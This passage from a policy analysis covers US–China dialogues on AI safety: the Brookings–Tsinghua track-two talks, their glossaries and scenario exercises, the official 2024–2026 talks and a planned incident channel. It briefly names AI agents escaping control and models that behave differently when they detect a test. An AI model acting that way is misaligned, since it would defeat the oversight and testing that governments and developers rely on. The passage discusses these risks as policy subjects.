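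Defenders reply that some signatories, including Lam, Ong and the CAICT researchers, advise governments or work for them. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences signed the first three statements while serving on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the scientific panel. The IDAIS regulars also come closer than most groups in AI to Haas's idea of an epistemic community, since they agree on what makes AI dangerous and what to do about it, and a few already work in government agencies.

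This answers the complaint about power better than the complaint about prior agreement. Agreement among like-minded people still has some use, because the signatures show officials in Washington and Beijing that serious people on the other side share a worry. But people who advise a government can rarely take public positions far beyond the government's own. That may be why the London statement discusses attacks by criminals and terrorists at length but doesn't mention attacks by states.

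## The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue on AI and national security

The dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) focuses on how states might use AI against each other, which the London scientists left out. Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, count 14 rounds between October 2019 and June 2026.

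According to Xiao and Zhu's *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI* (2024), the dialogue's founders were Fu Ying, the former vice-minister who later signed two of the IDAIS statements, and John Allen, a retired American general. Chris Meserole, who helped set up the dialogue at Brookings, explained the reasons for it in Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025), a public discussion among members of both teams. He said people in Washington and Beijing had begun to talk about an AI arms race, while the two governments hardly communicated about the technology. He and his colleagues also expected more from a two-country dialogue than from a global one, because they believed that norms on nuclear weapons had started between the two superpowers and then spread.

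### How a round works

The teams usually meet twice a year in a third country, often in Munich, and they met online during the pandemic. More than 40 people attended the February 2026 meeting. CISS has a pool of nearly 30 Chinese experts who hold their own meetings between rounds, though not all of them travel to the dialogue.

The organisers agreed at the start to keep the dialogue private, and they published nothing about it for the first few years. Meserole thinks this took pressure off the conversations. He thinks the dinners helped too, because people who had already met in person found it easier to continue online.

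Before the early rounds, each team wrote memos on how it thought AI systems fail. Meserole considers these the most useful of the dialogue's memos. If American officers believe that their Chinese counterparts don't understand the technology's flaws, they may expect China to rush unsafe systems into service and feel they have to do the same. A competent Chinese memo weakens the case for rushing. Meserole says the memos helped answer people who wanted to deploy military AI before it was ready, but he did not name a programme that slowed down as a result.

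Both governments hear about the meetings. According to Xiao and Zhu, the two institutions invite official observers and send summary reports to government departments, which brings the dialogue close to track 1.5. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) gives more detail about how Americans brief their government, but it does not name the convener of the track-two meeting it describes. The American participants met Pentagon officials beforehand and planned to meet them again afterwards. One of them, a former senior official, described debriefing old colleagues "over a beer" and hoped that the Chinese participants did the same.

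In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), R. David Edelman, a former US official who takes part in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, said governments have "total deniability" over the results. This deniability lets officials test ideas safely but also makes the dialogue's influence hard to trace.

### Scenario exercises

Jacquelyn Schneider, a wargaming specialist at the Hoover Institution, designed many of the dialogue's exercises. The first were short hypothetical cases, meant to get participants away from their prepared scripts. They included the use of nuclear weapons, which participants proved ready to discuss. Schneider writes her scenarios so that nobody can tell which country's system has malfunctioned. At later meetings, American and Chinese participants played on the same team and tried to stop an AI error from escalating a conventional war.

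The Thailand series used a similar exercise, in which an autonomous weapon from one imaginary country kills a pilot from another, and the country that owns it says the algorithm made a mistake. The participants soon recognised that nobody would believe this explanation without evidence of careful testing. According to the former senior official, the exercise persuaded the Chinese participants that general principles were not enough, and the group went on to draft testing standards. This is an American's account of what the Chinese learned, but the group's later work on standards makes it more believable.

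The two teams in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue take turns writing the scenarios. Schneider says their choices reveal which dangers each side worries about most. The subjects have changed over time. Early discussions covered target identification and the laws of war. At the November 2025 round, participants worked on threats from non-state actors and on AI systems that behave inconsistently, according to Tsinghua CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held* (2025).

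### Two glossaries

The dialogue's best-known product is a glossary, which the people involved describe differently. Andrew Forrest, whose Minderoo Foundation helps fund the dialogue, called it a "common glossary". Xiao and Zhu report "consensus on 25 terms". But Brookings describes parallel glossaries, one by each team, and Ryan Hass and Colin Kahl, two leading American members, wrote in 2024 that the teams were not seeking shared definitions. The teams compared definitions published by their own governments' agencies.

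The documents fit the American description better. Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024) gives the Chinese working group's own definitions, beginning with a general definition of weapons. The consensus that Xiao and Zhu mention may have been about which terms to include. They also say the teams still disagreed about how to distinguish autonomy from intelligence.

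Parallel definitions can still prevent misunderstandings. Jack Shanahan, a retired American general who took part in the Thailand series, said the two sides talked past each other about lethal autonomous weapons until they put their definitions in writing. If a government promised to limit such weapons but defined them more narrowly than its rival did, it could keep its promise and still deploy the systems its rival feared. The rival would then think the government had cheated.

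This work is slow. Xiao Qian of CISS was encouraged by the joint glossary of nuclear terms that the five recognised nuclear powers published in 2022, but that glossary took ten years to write. At the twelfth round, in February 2025, the teams proposed 20 terms for AI risks and each defined nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). A year later they were clarifying the terms related to "loss of control", according to Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Hosts the XIV Round of U.S.-China Dialogue on AI* (2026). That seems a good choice, since even the UN panel and the International AI Safety Report define loss of control differently.

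### Three administrations

The dialogue began in Donald Trump's first term and continued through Joe Biden's term into Trump's second, apparently without a break. Xiao and Zhu say that the teams kept to two meetings a year even when relations were at their worst, and the total of 11 rounds by January 2025 supports this. The teams also met twice in 2025, in February and November, although the two governments fought over tariffs, chips and rare earths in the nine months between.

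As Xiao points out, the US and Chinese governments held no official AI dialogue for more than two years after May 2024. The unofficial teams met at least three times in that period.

Many participants have stayed with the dialogue. Xiao was at the first meeting and appeared with Edelman at a UN conference in Geneva in 2026. Hass and Edelman both speak of seven years' experience of the dialogue. Meserole left Brookings to run the Frontier Model Forum, but in January 2025 he still described himself as a participant in all 11 rounds. The leaders have changed. Kahl took over the American delegation after serving as a senior Pentagon official under Biden, and Da Wei, the director of CISS, spoke for the Chinese side in Dubai. The dialogue has therefore continued through a change of leaders, which IDAIS has not yet had.

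The teams have found it easier to keep meeting than to make progress. Xiao said in 2025 that geopolitical tension had limited what they achieved, and that new sanctions made it harder to hold the dialogue. So American leverage, at least in the form of export controls, seems to have hindered the dialogue more than it helped. Edelman thinks mutual interest, rather than trust, sustains the dialogue. That interest may grow as AI spreads, because both countries fear attacks by non-state actors. If so, a loss of American leverage should harm the dialogue less than it would harm the testing institutes' access to unreleased models. This is only a prediction, because the United States still has most of its leverage.

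Funding may be a more immediate problem. In 2024 Brookings named two private funders, the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation. In January 2025 Kahl said the dialogue would not be possible without Minderoo.

### The Lima statement and other results

The strongest claim that the dialogue influenced policy concerns nuclear weapons. In April 2024, Hass and Kahl wrote that both teams agreed that humans, not AI systems, must control the final decision to use nuclear weapons. Biden and Xi Jinping endorsed this principle in Lima that November. Kahl presented the endorsement as a success for the dialogue. Forrest went further, saying the progress "came from the publication of a common glossary". Forrest's explanation does not fit the dates, because the teams published the glossaries in August, four months after Hass and Kahl reported the agreement.

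Kahl's claim is more plausible. The experts had agreed on the principle before the presidents did, and they had ways to tell both governments. But human control of nuclear weapons is easy to support, and officials could have reached that principle on their own. Schneider noted that the United States had already published policies on military AI while China had not, so if the dialogue had an effect, it was probably on the Chinese side. A Chinese official's account of why Xi agreed would be much better evidence than the order of events.

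The first official AI talks, in Geneva in May 2024, are evidence against the dialogue's influence. Hass and Kahl had published suggested topics a month earlier, including military escalation and attacks on critical infrastructure. Hass has since called the American effort "shambolic", because the two sides arrived expecting to discuss different things. Experts cannot force officials to prepare properly, but helping governments prepare was one of the dialogue's purposes, and it doesn't seem to have helped much in this case.

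Hass says that progress is jagged, with some meetings seeming to achieve nothing before sudden improvements. The record is consistent with this, since the teams published nothing for several years and then, in 2024, could point to the glossaries and the Lima statement. But by then ChatGPT had made AI an urgent subject and the two presidents had agreed to hold official talks, so the improvement may have come more from political demand than from the earlier meetings. The claim is also hard to disprove, because an organiser can describe any fruitless meeting as preparation for a later success.

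Members of both teams have since published more detailed ideas. Sisson, in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, divides an AI-powered military crisis into four phases: something starts it, a military system acts, the action causes harm, and the injured state responds. Governments can't address every possible cause at once, so Sisson compares three ways to rank them:

- by risk, meaning the probability of a crisis multiplied by its seriousness;
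- by the number of foreseeable scenarios in which a type of system could cause one;
- by how soon the technology will be ready for military use.

None of these works well alone. Nobody has enough data to estimate the probabilities, some scenarios are impossible to foresee, and an immature technology can suddenly become usable. In a reply, Sun Chenghao of CISS proposes starting with the systems closest to deployment while monitoring the others. Sun also warns that people often have little real chance to intervene in systems nominally under human control, a problem that applies to the Lima principle too.

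Kahl, who also replied, proposes that the two militaries notify each other of exercises with AI-enabled forces such as drone swarms, agree on how to verify that official calls aren't deepfakes, and adopt standard procedures for communicating after an AI system causes unintended harm. The incident channel the two governments were working on in November 2026 resembles the last proposal. But crisis lines are an old idea, and officials could have thought of one without this dialogue.

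Verification would be harder. Kahl points out that it is extremely difficult to tell from outside whether a drone or satellite uses AI, and an inspector who looked inside might learn military secrets.

### Giving away too much

In their Institute for AI Policy and Strategy brief on which subjects are safe to discuss, Guest and Williams explain that revealing how capable a country's AI systems are can be harmful even without technical details, because a rival could use the information to find weak points or act more boldly once it knows what it faces.

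Within most subjects there are safer and riskier things to talk about:

| Subject | Safer | Riskier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Testing models | How to test whether a model can evade human oversight | How to test whether a model can help build a biological weapon |
| Keeping dangerous AI from spreading | When researchers should hold back a publication | How a company protects its model weights |
| Regulation | Whether one regulator works better than several | Which dangers look most urgent in unreleased models |
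| Technical safety | How to keep AI systems safe when they interact | How to improve the human feedback used in training |

The two kinds of test differ in how easily a rival could misuse the methods behind them. To find out whether a model has a dangerous ability, evaluators often try to draw that ability out, for example with extra training. A rival who learned how to do this for biological weapons could use the method to make a weapon. It is harder to imagine a state attacking another with a model's ability to escape human control, although Guest and Williams concede that the methods used to test for it could help someone build more capable agents.

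Participants can also reveal sensitive information while discussing a safer subject. If one of them mentions that a company has started to test for a particular danger, the others may conclude that its models are close to posing that danger. Schneider sees a benefit in the scenario exercises because each side's choice of scenarios shows what it fears, but by Guest and Williams' reasoning the choice might also reveal what its researchers have seen. The glossaries are less risky, at least where the teams used definitions that their governments had already published. Kahl's suggestion that the two countries exchange documents on how they test AI in weapons and command systems is riskier, even though he excludes the code.

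Guest and Williams deliberately leave out espionage, which participants seem to take for granted. The former official in the Thailand series assumed that somebody at every meeting was collecting information on the Americans, and didn't mind, because the Americans' message would arrive faster through Chinese intelligence. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that former officials think talks on AI safety also give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials presumably expect to learn similar things about the United States.

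### A dialogue that writes a joint text

The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, an American organisation, and the China-U.S. Green Fund run an unofficial dialogue on the digital economy, which works differently. Its eighth round, in Beijing in October 2025, ended with a joint document, National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025). The participants recommended that

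- neither country should conduct cyberattacks on the other's AI data centres or critical infrastructure;
- the two governments should begin talks on AI safety and security, with a focus on testing methods that work together;
- leading AI companies and safety experts should hold a high-level dialogue on loss of control that is "not subject to bilateral pressures".

They also had trouble with definitions. The Chinese word *anquan* can mean either safety or security, so an agreement on "AI safety" might cover different things in each language.

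Joint recommendations are easier to trace in policy than parallel glossaries. Seven months after the round, Trump and Xi agreed to start official talks on AI. But they may not have needed the dialogue's advice. They had met in South Korea on the last day of the round, and Sun writes that both sides said afterwards that they would continue to cooperate on AI. A pledge to leave each other's AI data centres alone would be better evidence of influence, because it is a much less obvious idea than official talks.

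A consensus document can also tie AI safety to other demands. This one recommends that both governments move away from broad restrictions on advanced chips, and proposes trials of Chinese robots in American factories. The Chinese delegation included the executive secretary of China's semiconductor industry association. A sceptical official in Washington could easily treat the safety recommendations as part of a trade deal. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams avoid this problem by keeping to security and publishing mostly separate texts, but this gives outsiders less material for tracing their influence on policy.

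### Independence and self-assessment

Chinese participants probably can't say much about policy that their government doesn't want them to say. In the volume by Xiao and colleagues, Xiao praises Beijing's openness to dialogue and asks Washington to change its mindset, but makes no comparable request of Beijing. Chinese participants are freer to disagree about technology. At the 2025 discussion, Lu Chuanying of the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies doubted that current methods would lead to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that equals or surpasses human thinking. Xiao replied that some Chinese scientists strongly believe it is coming.

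The objection is partly right, but a Chinese scholar without official connections would be less useful, because nobody in Beijing would have to listen to them. Concordia AI's newsletter, aisafetychina, says published views like Xiao's are not official policy but help shape the debate in China. The Americans can therefore treat what they hear as evidence of what Beijing might tolerate. The early memos also help show whether a team understands AI, because it needs that understanding to write a good account of how AI systems fail, but not to repeat its government's position.

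American participants also have political ties, which may be a disadvantage when their party is out of power. Kahl served under Biden, so Trump administration officials may be less willing to listen to him than Chinese officials are to listen to Xiao.

The second objection, that the organisers judge their own success, is harder to answer. Nearly all the evidence about the dialogue comes from its members, its two host institutions or a donor. Xiao said in 2025 that the teams had achieved their original objectives, which were mainly to build a channel of communication and mutual understanding. But a dialogue can provide a channel of communication simply by continuing. Edelman answers sceptics by saying that busy officials need outside experts to prepare ideas, a point Founders Pledge also makes. He has worked in government and is probably right, but this explains why officials might use the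 dialogue's work without showing that they did.

The members do admit weaknesses, such as slow progress and the effect of sanctions, which makes their account more credible. Brookings and CISS could make that account easier to check by publishing the summary reports they sent to their governments, after a delay of perhaps five years. Any reports from the first rounds are already older than that. The official observers could then say, anonymously if necessary, which ideas were new to them and whether they passed any on.

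## The official US–China talks on AI

The official US–China talks on AI are the best test of whether unofficial work reaches governments, because experts from the two countries had been discussing AI for more than four years before their governments first did. If the experts' work reaches governments, it should affect whom they send, what they discuss and what they agree on.

### Geneva and Lima

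The first official talks, in Geneva in May 2024, went badly. The United States sent technical experts to discuss the risks of advanced models, while China sent diplomats who wanted Washington to ease its export controls on chips. The American experts had no authority over export controls, and the Chinese diplomats were not the right people to ask about testing models. Afterwards the White House said it had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China, and Beijing said it had protested against American restrictions. The two governments held no second round while Joe Biden was president.

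The Brookings–Tsinghua experts did not prevent this mismatch, but Beijing may have understood the American agenda and sent diplomats anyway because it cared more about chips. In that case, better preparation by experts would not have helped much.

The Lima statement on human control of nuclear weapons came six months later. It required little of either country, whatever the Brookings–Tsinghua experts contributed to it. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022, so only China had to take a new position. The principle covers only the decision to launch, so both countries can still use AI in early-warning systems or to advise the person who decides. Neither side can check whether the other complies. The United States does not seem to have offered chips or anything else in return, so the agreement probably didn't depend on American leverage.

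### From Beijing to Shenzhen

Official contact on AI resumed under Donald Trump. In May 2026, Trump and Xi announced at a summit in Beijing that their governments would talk about AI safety. Details were still scant in September, according to Kimmel, a former American diplomat who wrote for ChinaTalk about what the two leaders could do.

On 20 September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who lead their countries' trade negotiations, discussed AI during trade talks in New York. According to Hong Kong Economic Journal's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on a formal dialogue, including an emergency line for AI incidents. He wanted the two sides to agree on the main risks, such as AI agents that escape control and attacks by non-state actors, and expected officials to meet again in Shenzhen in about two months. Global Times' *China, US hold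 first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry called the New York meeting the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' trade mechanism.

Trump sounded much less interested in public. On 24 September, the day he met Xi in Washington, he posted that he wanted to leave "super intelligence", his preferred name for AI, "exactly where it is", and added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Department of Justice). Hours later, Xi stood beside him and said that AI must always be under human control. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, took this as an early sign that what the administration said in public did not fully match its private diplomacy.

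Late the next evening the White House published a fact sheet on the summit, and Beijing published its own list of results on 26 September. Both governments announced a dialogue and an incident channel, in slightly different terms:

| | White House | Beijing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name of the dialogue | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Subject | risks and benefits | risks and benefits |
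| Next exchange | by November 2026 | in November 2026 |
| Incident channel | for "SI incidents" | for "AI incidents" |

According to the White House, both leaders agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". The Chinese list of outcomes, published in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), uses "AI" instead. The difference is harmless as long as Washington treats the two terms as synonyms. If American officials later decided that "super intelligence" meant only systems far beyond human ability, the two sides would have agreed to report different things.

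The White House also set limits. Michael Kratsios, who directs its science and technology office, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (reported in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

Bessent gave more detail on the American plans on 10 November, at a gala of the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York. He said that Trump had directed the dialogue and that it would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and maintain human oversight, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). The two governments would exchange practices for testing models and warn each other of serious incidents. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that there was no commitment to slow AI development.

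### Whether September produced an agreement

Kelly, Mishra and Murphy wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the Washington summit had ended without a formal AI agreement, although American officials had announced plans for an incident line beforehand. This seems to contradict the White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). Timing probably explains the difference. The Institute for Security and Technology, which published the post, last edited it at 5:50 pm Washington time on 25 September, and the fact sheet went online at 11:29 that night.

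Their description still holds in a narrower sense. The governments issued separate summaries instead of a joint text, and they announced no limit on AI, no testing standard and no definition of an incident. They agreed to talk and to set up a way to communicate in an emergency. That is more than the Geneva talks achieved, because neither government followed through on any plan to continue them.

### The November exchange and the incident channel

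It is unclear whether the exchange due in November took place. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Xi said the two countries should coordinate to guard against the security risks of AI and keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The two governments could count that conversation as the exchange, but there is no sign that they have.

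Five days later, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the dialogue as scheduled for November. This is weak evidence that it had not yet happened, because the description comes from a photo caption that may just repeat the September announcement. A comparison with trade provides slightly stronger evidence. The new US–China Board of Trade held its first meeting by video on 13 November, and China's commerce ministry announced this within a week, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) in The Straits Times. If the AI talks had taken place, one would expect a similar announcement, unless one of the governments preferred to keep them quiet.

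BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) claims that the leaders agreed in Shenzhen to establish minimum guardrails for AI safety. BigGo is a news aggregator, so its claim needs confirmation from one of the governments. The claim is also hard to reconcile with Trump's public position at the same APEC meeting, where he opposed global rules that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

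Beijing has confirmed the New York meeting, the creation of the dialogue, the November date and the plan for an incident channel. In late September a spokesperson said China was willing to continue the exchanges, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Bessent is the source for the more detailed agenda, which includes an exchange of testing practices.

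Neither government seems to have named who would run the channel. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements did not identify the staff or explain what would happen after an alert. Bessent and He lead the dialogue, but a finance minister and a vice-premier will not monitor the channel themselves. China's commerce ministry has said follow-up will go through the trade mechanism, which suggests economic officials are at least coordinating the work. These officials would need a quick way to reach people who understand AI models and people who can order a company or a military unit to stop.

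A hotline between governments is of little use if one side doesn't answer. When a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in 2023, the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, tried to call his Chinese counterpart on the two militaries' crisis line. According to Kimmel, the Chinese military did not connect the call. Officials may be most reluctant to answer when they don't yet know what their leaders want to say.

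It is also unclear what would count as an incident, as Berkowitz (2026) pointed out the day after the summit in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Before the summit, the United States had proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security. Under that threshold, the channel might not have been used for the Hugging Face break-in, which harmed two companies and was no obvious threat to China. A lower threshold would cover such cases but would require each government to tell its rival about embarrassing failures at its own companies. The choice of threshold matters more than the channel's technology. It is a good subject for the unofficial dialogues because their members can work through examples without admitting that any of them happened.

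The two militaries may soon have a separate arrangement too. The Chinese list includes a plan for them to sign a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. Officials would then have to know which channel to use if an AI-controlled drone malfunctioned.

### What brought the governments back

Members of unofficial dialogues can point to several similarities between their proposals and what the governments did. The National Committee's dialogue on the digital economy asked for official talks focused on testing methods, and a year later Bessent told the same organisation about talks on testing. He also named non-state actors and runaway agents as subjects of the talks, ten months after the Brookings and Tsinghua teams had discussed similar risks. The incident channel resembles one of Kahl's proposals.

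These proposals are documented, and the recommendation for official talks clearly came before the May summit. But officials do not seem to have publicly credited any of them, and anyone worried about AI in 2026 might have chosen the same subjects. In September, Kimmel wrote that both governments were only beginning to develop positions and recruit experts, and urged them to "get closer to the margins of the Track II AI dialogues". This also counts against a strong influence, since the advice would be odd if officials had already been drawing heavily on the dialogues.

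Bessent says that Trump ordered the talks, which is direct testimony of the leaders' own interest, but it is weaker evidence than it might seem because a cabinet member has reasons to credit the president. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports that Kyle Chan, a Brookings fellow, said at an event there in October that a "green light from the top" in Beijing mattered a great deal. Leaders who meet three times in a year also need something to announce, and Kimmel warns that either side might want AI talks mainly as an extra item for an otherwise difficult summit.

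Earlier in September, Trump had dismissed existential fears about AI as a "sick conspiracy" to help China, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), but his administration proposed the incident channel within weeks. He may have been happy to exchange warnings with China while rejecting any limit on American companies. These positions are compatible, and they match what the two governments agreed.

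AI models' new hacking abilities are a plausible cause of the May announcement. Anthropic had restricted its Mythos model in April because of its skill at hacking, and Chinese experts were discussing the model in May. The timing fits, but no officials have said publicly that Mythos changed their minds.

The break-in at Hugging Face took place in July, so it can't explain why the leaders agreed to talk in May, but it probably helps explain why the talks turned to an incident channel. Bessent mentioned runaway agents as a subject for the dialogue. In the same interview, he held OpenAI's management responsible for the attack and said the laboratories could slow down at any time. His remarks link the official agenda to the incident more directly than any evidence links it to track two. However, his remedy for the incident was corporate responsibility, which a hotline to Beijing would not provide.

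Company leaders, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, had also called for stricter regulation after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of racing towards superintelligence. On 23 September Amodei asked the UN Security Council for a global alert system. Roytburg notes how similar this was to the American proposal, but Bessent had met He three days before the speech, so Bessent wasn't responding to it. The companies could have suggested the idea in private.

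Similarly, Chinese officials did not need to borrow Xi's language from Bengio. Roytburg thought it echoed Bengio's speech to the Security Council the day before, which had spoken of AI that remains under human control. But China had already used that phrase in its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023.

The talks seem most likely to have restarted because of the leaders' decision and the new hacking abilities, and to have focused on warnings because of the summer's incidents. Track two dialogues may have supplied some of the options officials chose from. Bessent's staff presumably know where the proposal for the channel came from, but they have not said publicly.

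Unofficial experts had access to officials after the September agreement. On 23 October the Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, discussed AI governance with John Thornton, a co-chair of the Asia Society's board of trustees, and the columnist Thomas Friedman, according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). Wang told them that the two countries should discuss globally applicable rules, which Kratsios had ruled out. Visitors like these can carry such a message home, but the governments had already decided to talk by then.

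The official dialogue is another way to judge the experts' influence. If both governments send people who can discuss testing and who have seen each other's agenda, that will show that someone learned from the Geneva talks. Track-two participants are well placed to help with this preparation, even if they had no part in the decision to hold talks.

### What former negotiators think is feasible

Kimmel asked seven former American officials and six people from track-two dialogues or AI safety work which subjects an official dialogue on AI safety should take up. The former officials had taken part in official talks with China under Obama, Trump or Biden. Each person rated twelve topics from 1 to 5 on feasibility (the chance that an official dialogue could make meaningful progress) and value (the topic's importance for reducing serious risks from advanced AI).

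Both groups broadly thought that cooperation would be valuable. The former officials put only two topics above 50% feasibility: nuclear risk, and using new AI models to close vulnerabilities in open-source software. The track-two group was more optimistic about nearly every topic and also considered the topics more urgent. On feasibility and value combined, four subjects did best:

- how current or near-future models could help people acquire chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons;
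- biosecurity controls on models;
- risks from non-state actors;
- nuclear risk.

The poll was very small, and Kimmel found the participants through professional contacts and referrals. If one official had changed a rating from 2 to 4, the group's average would have moved by almost 0.3 points, so the exact order of the topics means little. The gap in optimism is more interesting because it extends to almost every topic. Participants in unofficial dialogues have reasons to believe that dialogue works, while former officials who negotiated with China for years have seen a lot of it fail. The officials are probably the better guide to how governments behave, although most of their experience comes from subjects other than AI.

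Kimmel's examples of failure help explain their caution. After NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, China pulled back from contacts with the United States. In 2015 Xi and Obama agreed that neither government would knowingly support cyber theft of commercial secrets intended to help its companies compete. The agreement was short-lived, and neither side trusted the other to judge what a theft was intended to achieve. An AI agreement that depended on intentions would have the same weakness.

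Valuable subjects can also be risky to discuss. Weapons risks ranked near the top of the poll, but Guest and Williams put methods for testing whether a model can help build a biological weapon among the riskier subjects to share. Officials could start with less sensitive information, such as how they screen DNA orders. Kimmel similarly recommends a working group that begins with modest information sharing and becomes more ambitious later.

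The governments have chosen a somewhat different agenda. Both the poll's leading group and Bessent's list include non-state actors, but Bessent also wants to discuss runaway agents and tests before release. Neither government's September announcement about AI mentioned nuclear weapons, which the former officials consider one of the easiest subjects.

Speakers at the Brookings event in October were also cautious. Chan suggested "selective sharing", starting with limited information about incidents, some of it already public. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment thought technical exchanges, for instance on how to test models that behave differently when they detect a test, could improve safety without binding limits. James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, rejected arms control as a framework for now. He argued that the two countries see the risks differently and that nobody has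 the data such negotiations need. He considered standards and guidelines more realistic.

### A model from the sea

Some proposals for regular AI talks are modelled on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, which the American and Chinese defence ministers signed in January 1998. It commits the two militaries to regular meetings rather than setting up a hotline. Officers normally meet once a year, with working groups in between, to discuss dangerous encounters between their ships and aircraft and how to avoid more of them. An AI version would bring officials and technical experts together on a fixed schedule to review recent incidents, whether or not there had been an emergency. Kelly and colleagues argue in their title that the two governments need "a habit of talking" before the first AI crisis, and the maritime agreement was meant to create such a habit.

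The maritime agreement's record is mixed. In April 2001, a little over three years after the signing, a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance plane. The Chinese pilot died, and China held the American crew for 11 days. The militaries did use the agreement to discuss the collision, but only at a special meeting that September. They didn't agree on detailed rules of behaviour for encounters at sea until 2014. China cancelled the maritime meetings in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and they did not resume until April 2024. The militaries had plenty to discuss during that gap, since the Pentagon counted more than 180 risky intercepts of American aircraft in the two years to autumn 2023.

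But they did resume. The agreement has lasted through five American presidents, and officials had an existing format to return to when relations improved. The Geneva AI talks left no such format, which may be one reason the next official discussion of AI came more than two years later.

A similar agreement for AI would have to deal with incidents that governments don't know about. When two ships nearly collide, both crews see it, but an AI incident may begin inside a private company, and the company's own government may not hear of it for weeks. A consultative agreement would work only if each government first required its developers to report incidents at home, and the two governments would still have to decide what to share with each other. California's SB 53 already requires such reports, so some of the American information exists, but a state government holds it.

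### Chips for safety

Chinese negotiators have wanted to talk about chips since Geneva. Roytburg reports that looser export controls were among Xi's main requests for the September summit. Other countries support China on this. Pakistan, a founding member of the Chinese-led World AI Cooperation Organization, told the Security Council that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology".

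The argument for trading chips for safety is that American leverage may shrink over time. China wants the chips now, and Washington could supply them in instalments, stopping if Beijing broke its promises. China Daily cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the best Chinese models trailed American ones on benchmark scores by about 15% earlier in 2026, 9% in May and 3% in October. Small differences in scores can hide larger differences in ability, but the trend suggests that access to American chips may be worth less to China each year.

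There are good arguments against trading chips for safety promises. Washington can stop future shipments but can't take back chips that China has already installed, and the same chips can train military systems. Safety promises are also much harder to check than chip deliveries. Plan A is a proposed deal with China under which countries would declare their computing power and pause AI training by 2029. Kimmel doubts that Beijing would accept it, because Beijing may see such a deal as a covert way to contain China's rise. China is trying to reach nuclear parity with the United States instead of negotiating limits from a weaker position, and Kimmel thinks it would treat AI the same way. Offering chips might also lead Beijing to treat safety as a favour to Washington, even though it has its own reasons to fear attacks and accidents.

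Kimmel would leave export controls to the economic channels that already deal with them, but the AI dialogue is now part of an economic channel. Bessent and He lead both the AI dialogue and the trade talks, and China's commerce ministry speaks for both. The Chinese list of summit results mentions tariffs, Iran and giant pandas but not chip controls, so the governments have kept the subject out of their announced agreements. Keeping it out of the AI talks is harder when the same two people also negotiate on trade.

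Without chips to bargain with, the United States can offer mainly information and reassurance. This probably limits the dialogue to things both governments want anyway, such as warnings, testing methods and protection against non-state actors. Agreements on these subjects should survive a loss of American leverage because they don't depend on it. Pausing training or allowing inspections of data centres would be a much bigger concession for China. Beijing would accept either only if it became much more afraid of AI, or if Washington offered something valuable in return.

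Chip controls can still disrupt talks that don't cover them. In a 12 November editorial, *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026), China Daily accused Washington of contradicting itself by promoting AI cooperation while restricting technology exports. BigGo Finance reports that the United States then tightened its limits on advanced AI chips just before the Shenzhen summit. The leaders met anyway, and Xi repeated his call for coordination on AI risks, so the new limits did not end high-level contact. If the November exchange turns out not to have taken place, though, the limits will be an obvious possible reason. The trade truce between the two countries is another weak point. It expires on 10 January 2027 unless they extend it, and the officials who would have to save it also run the AI dialogue.

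## Scientists' channels during and after the Cold War

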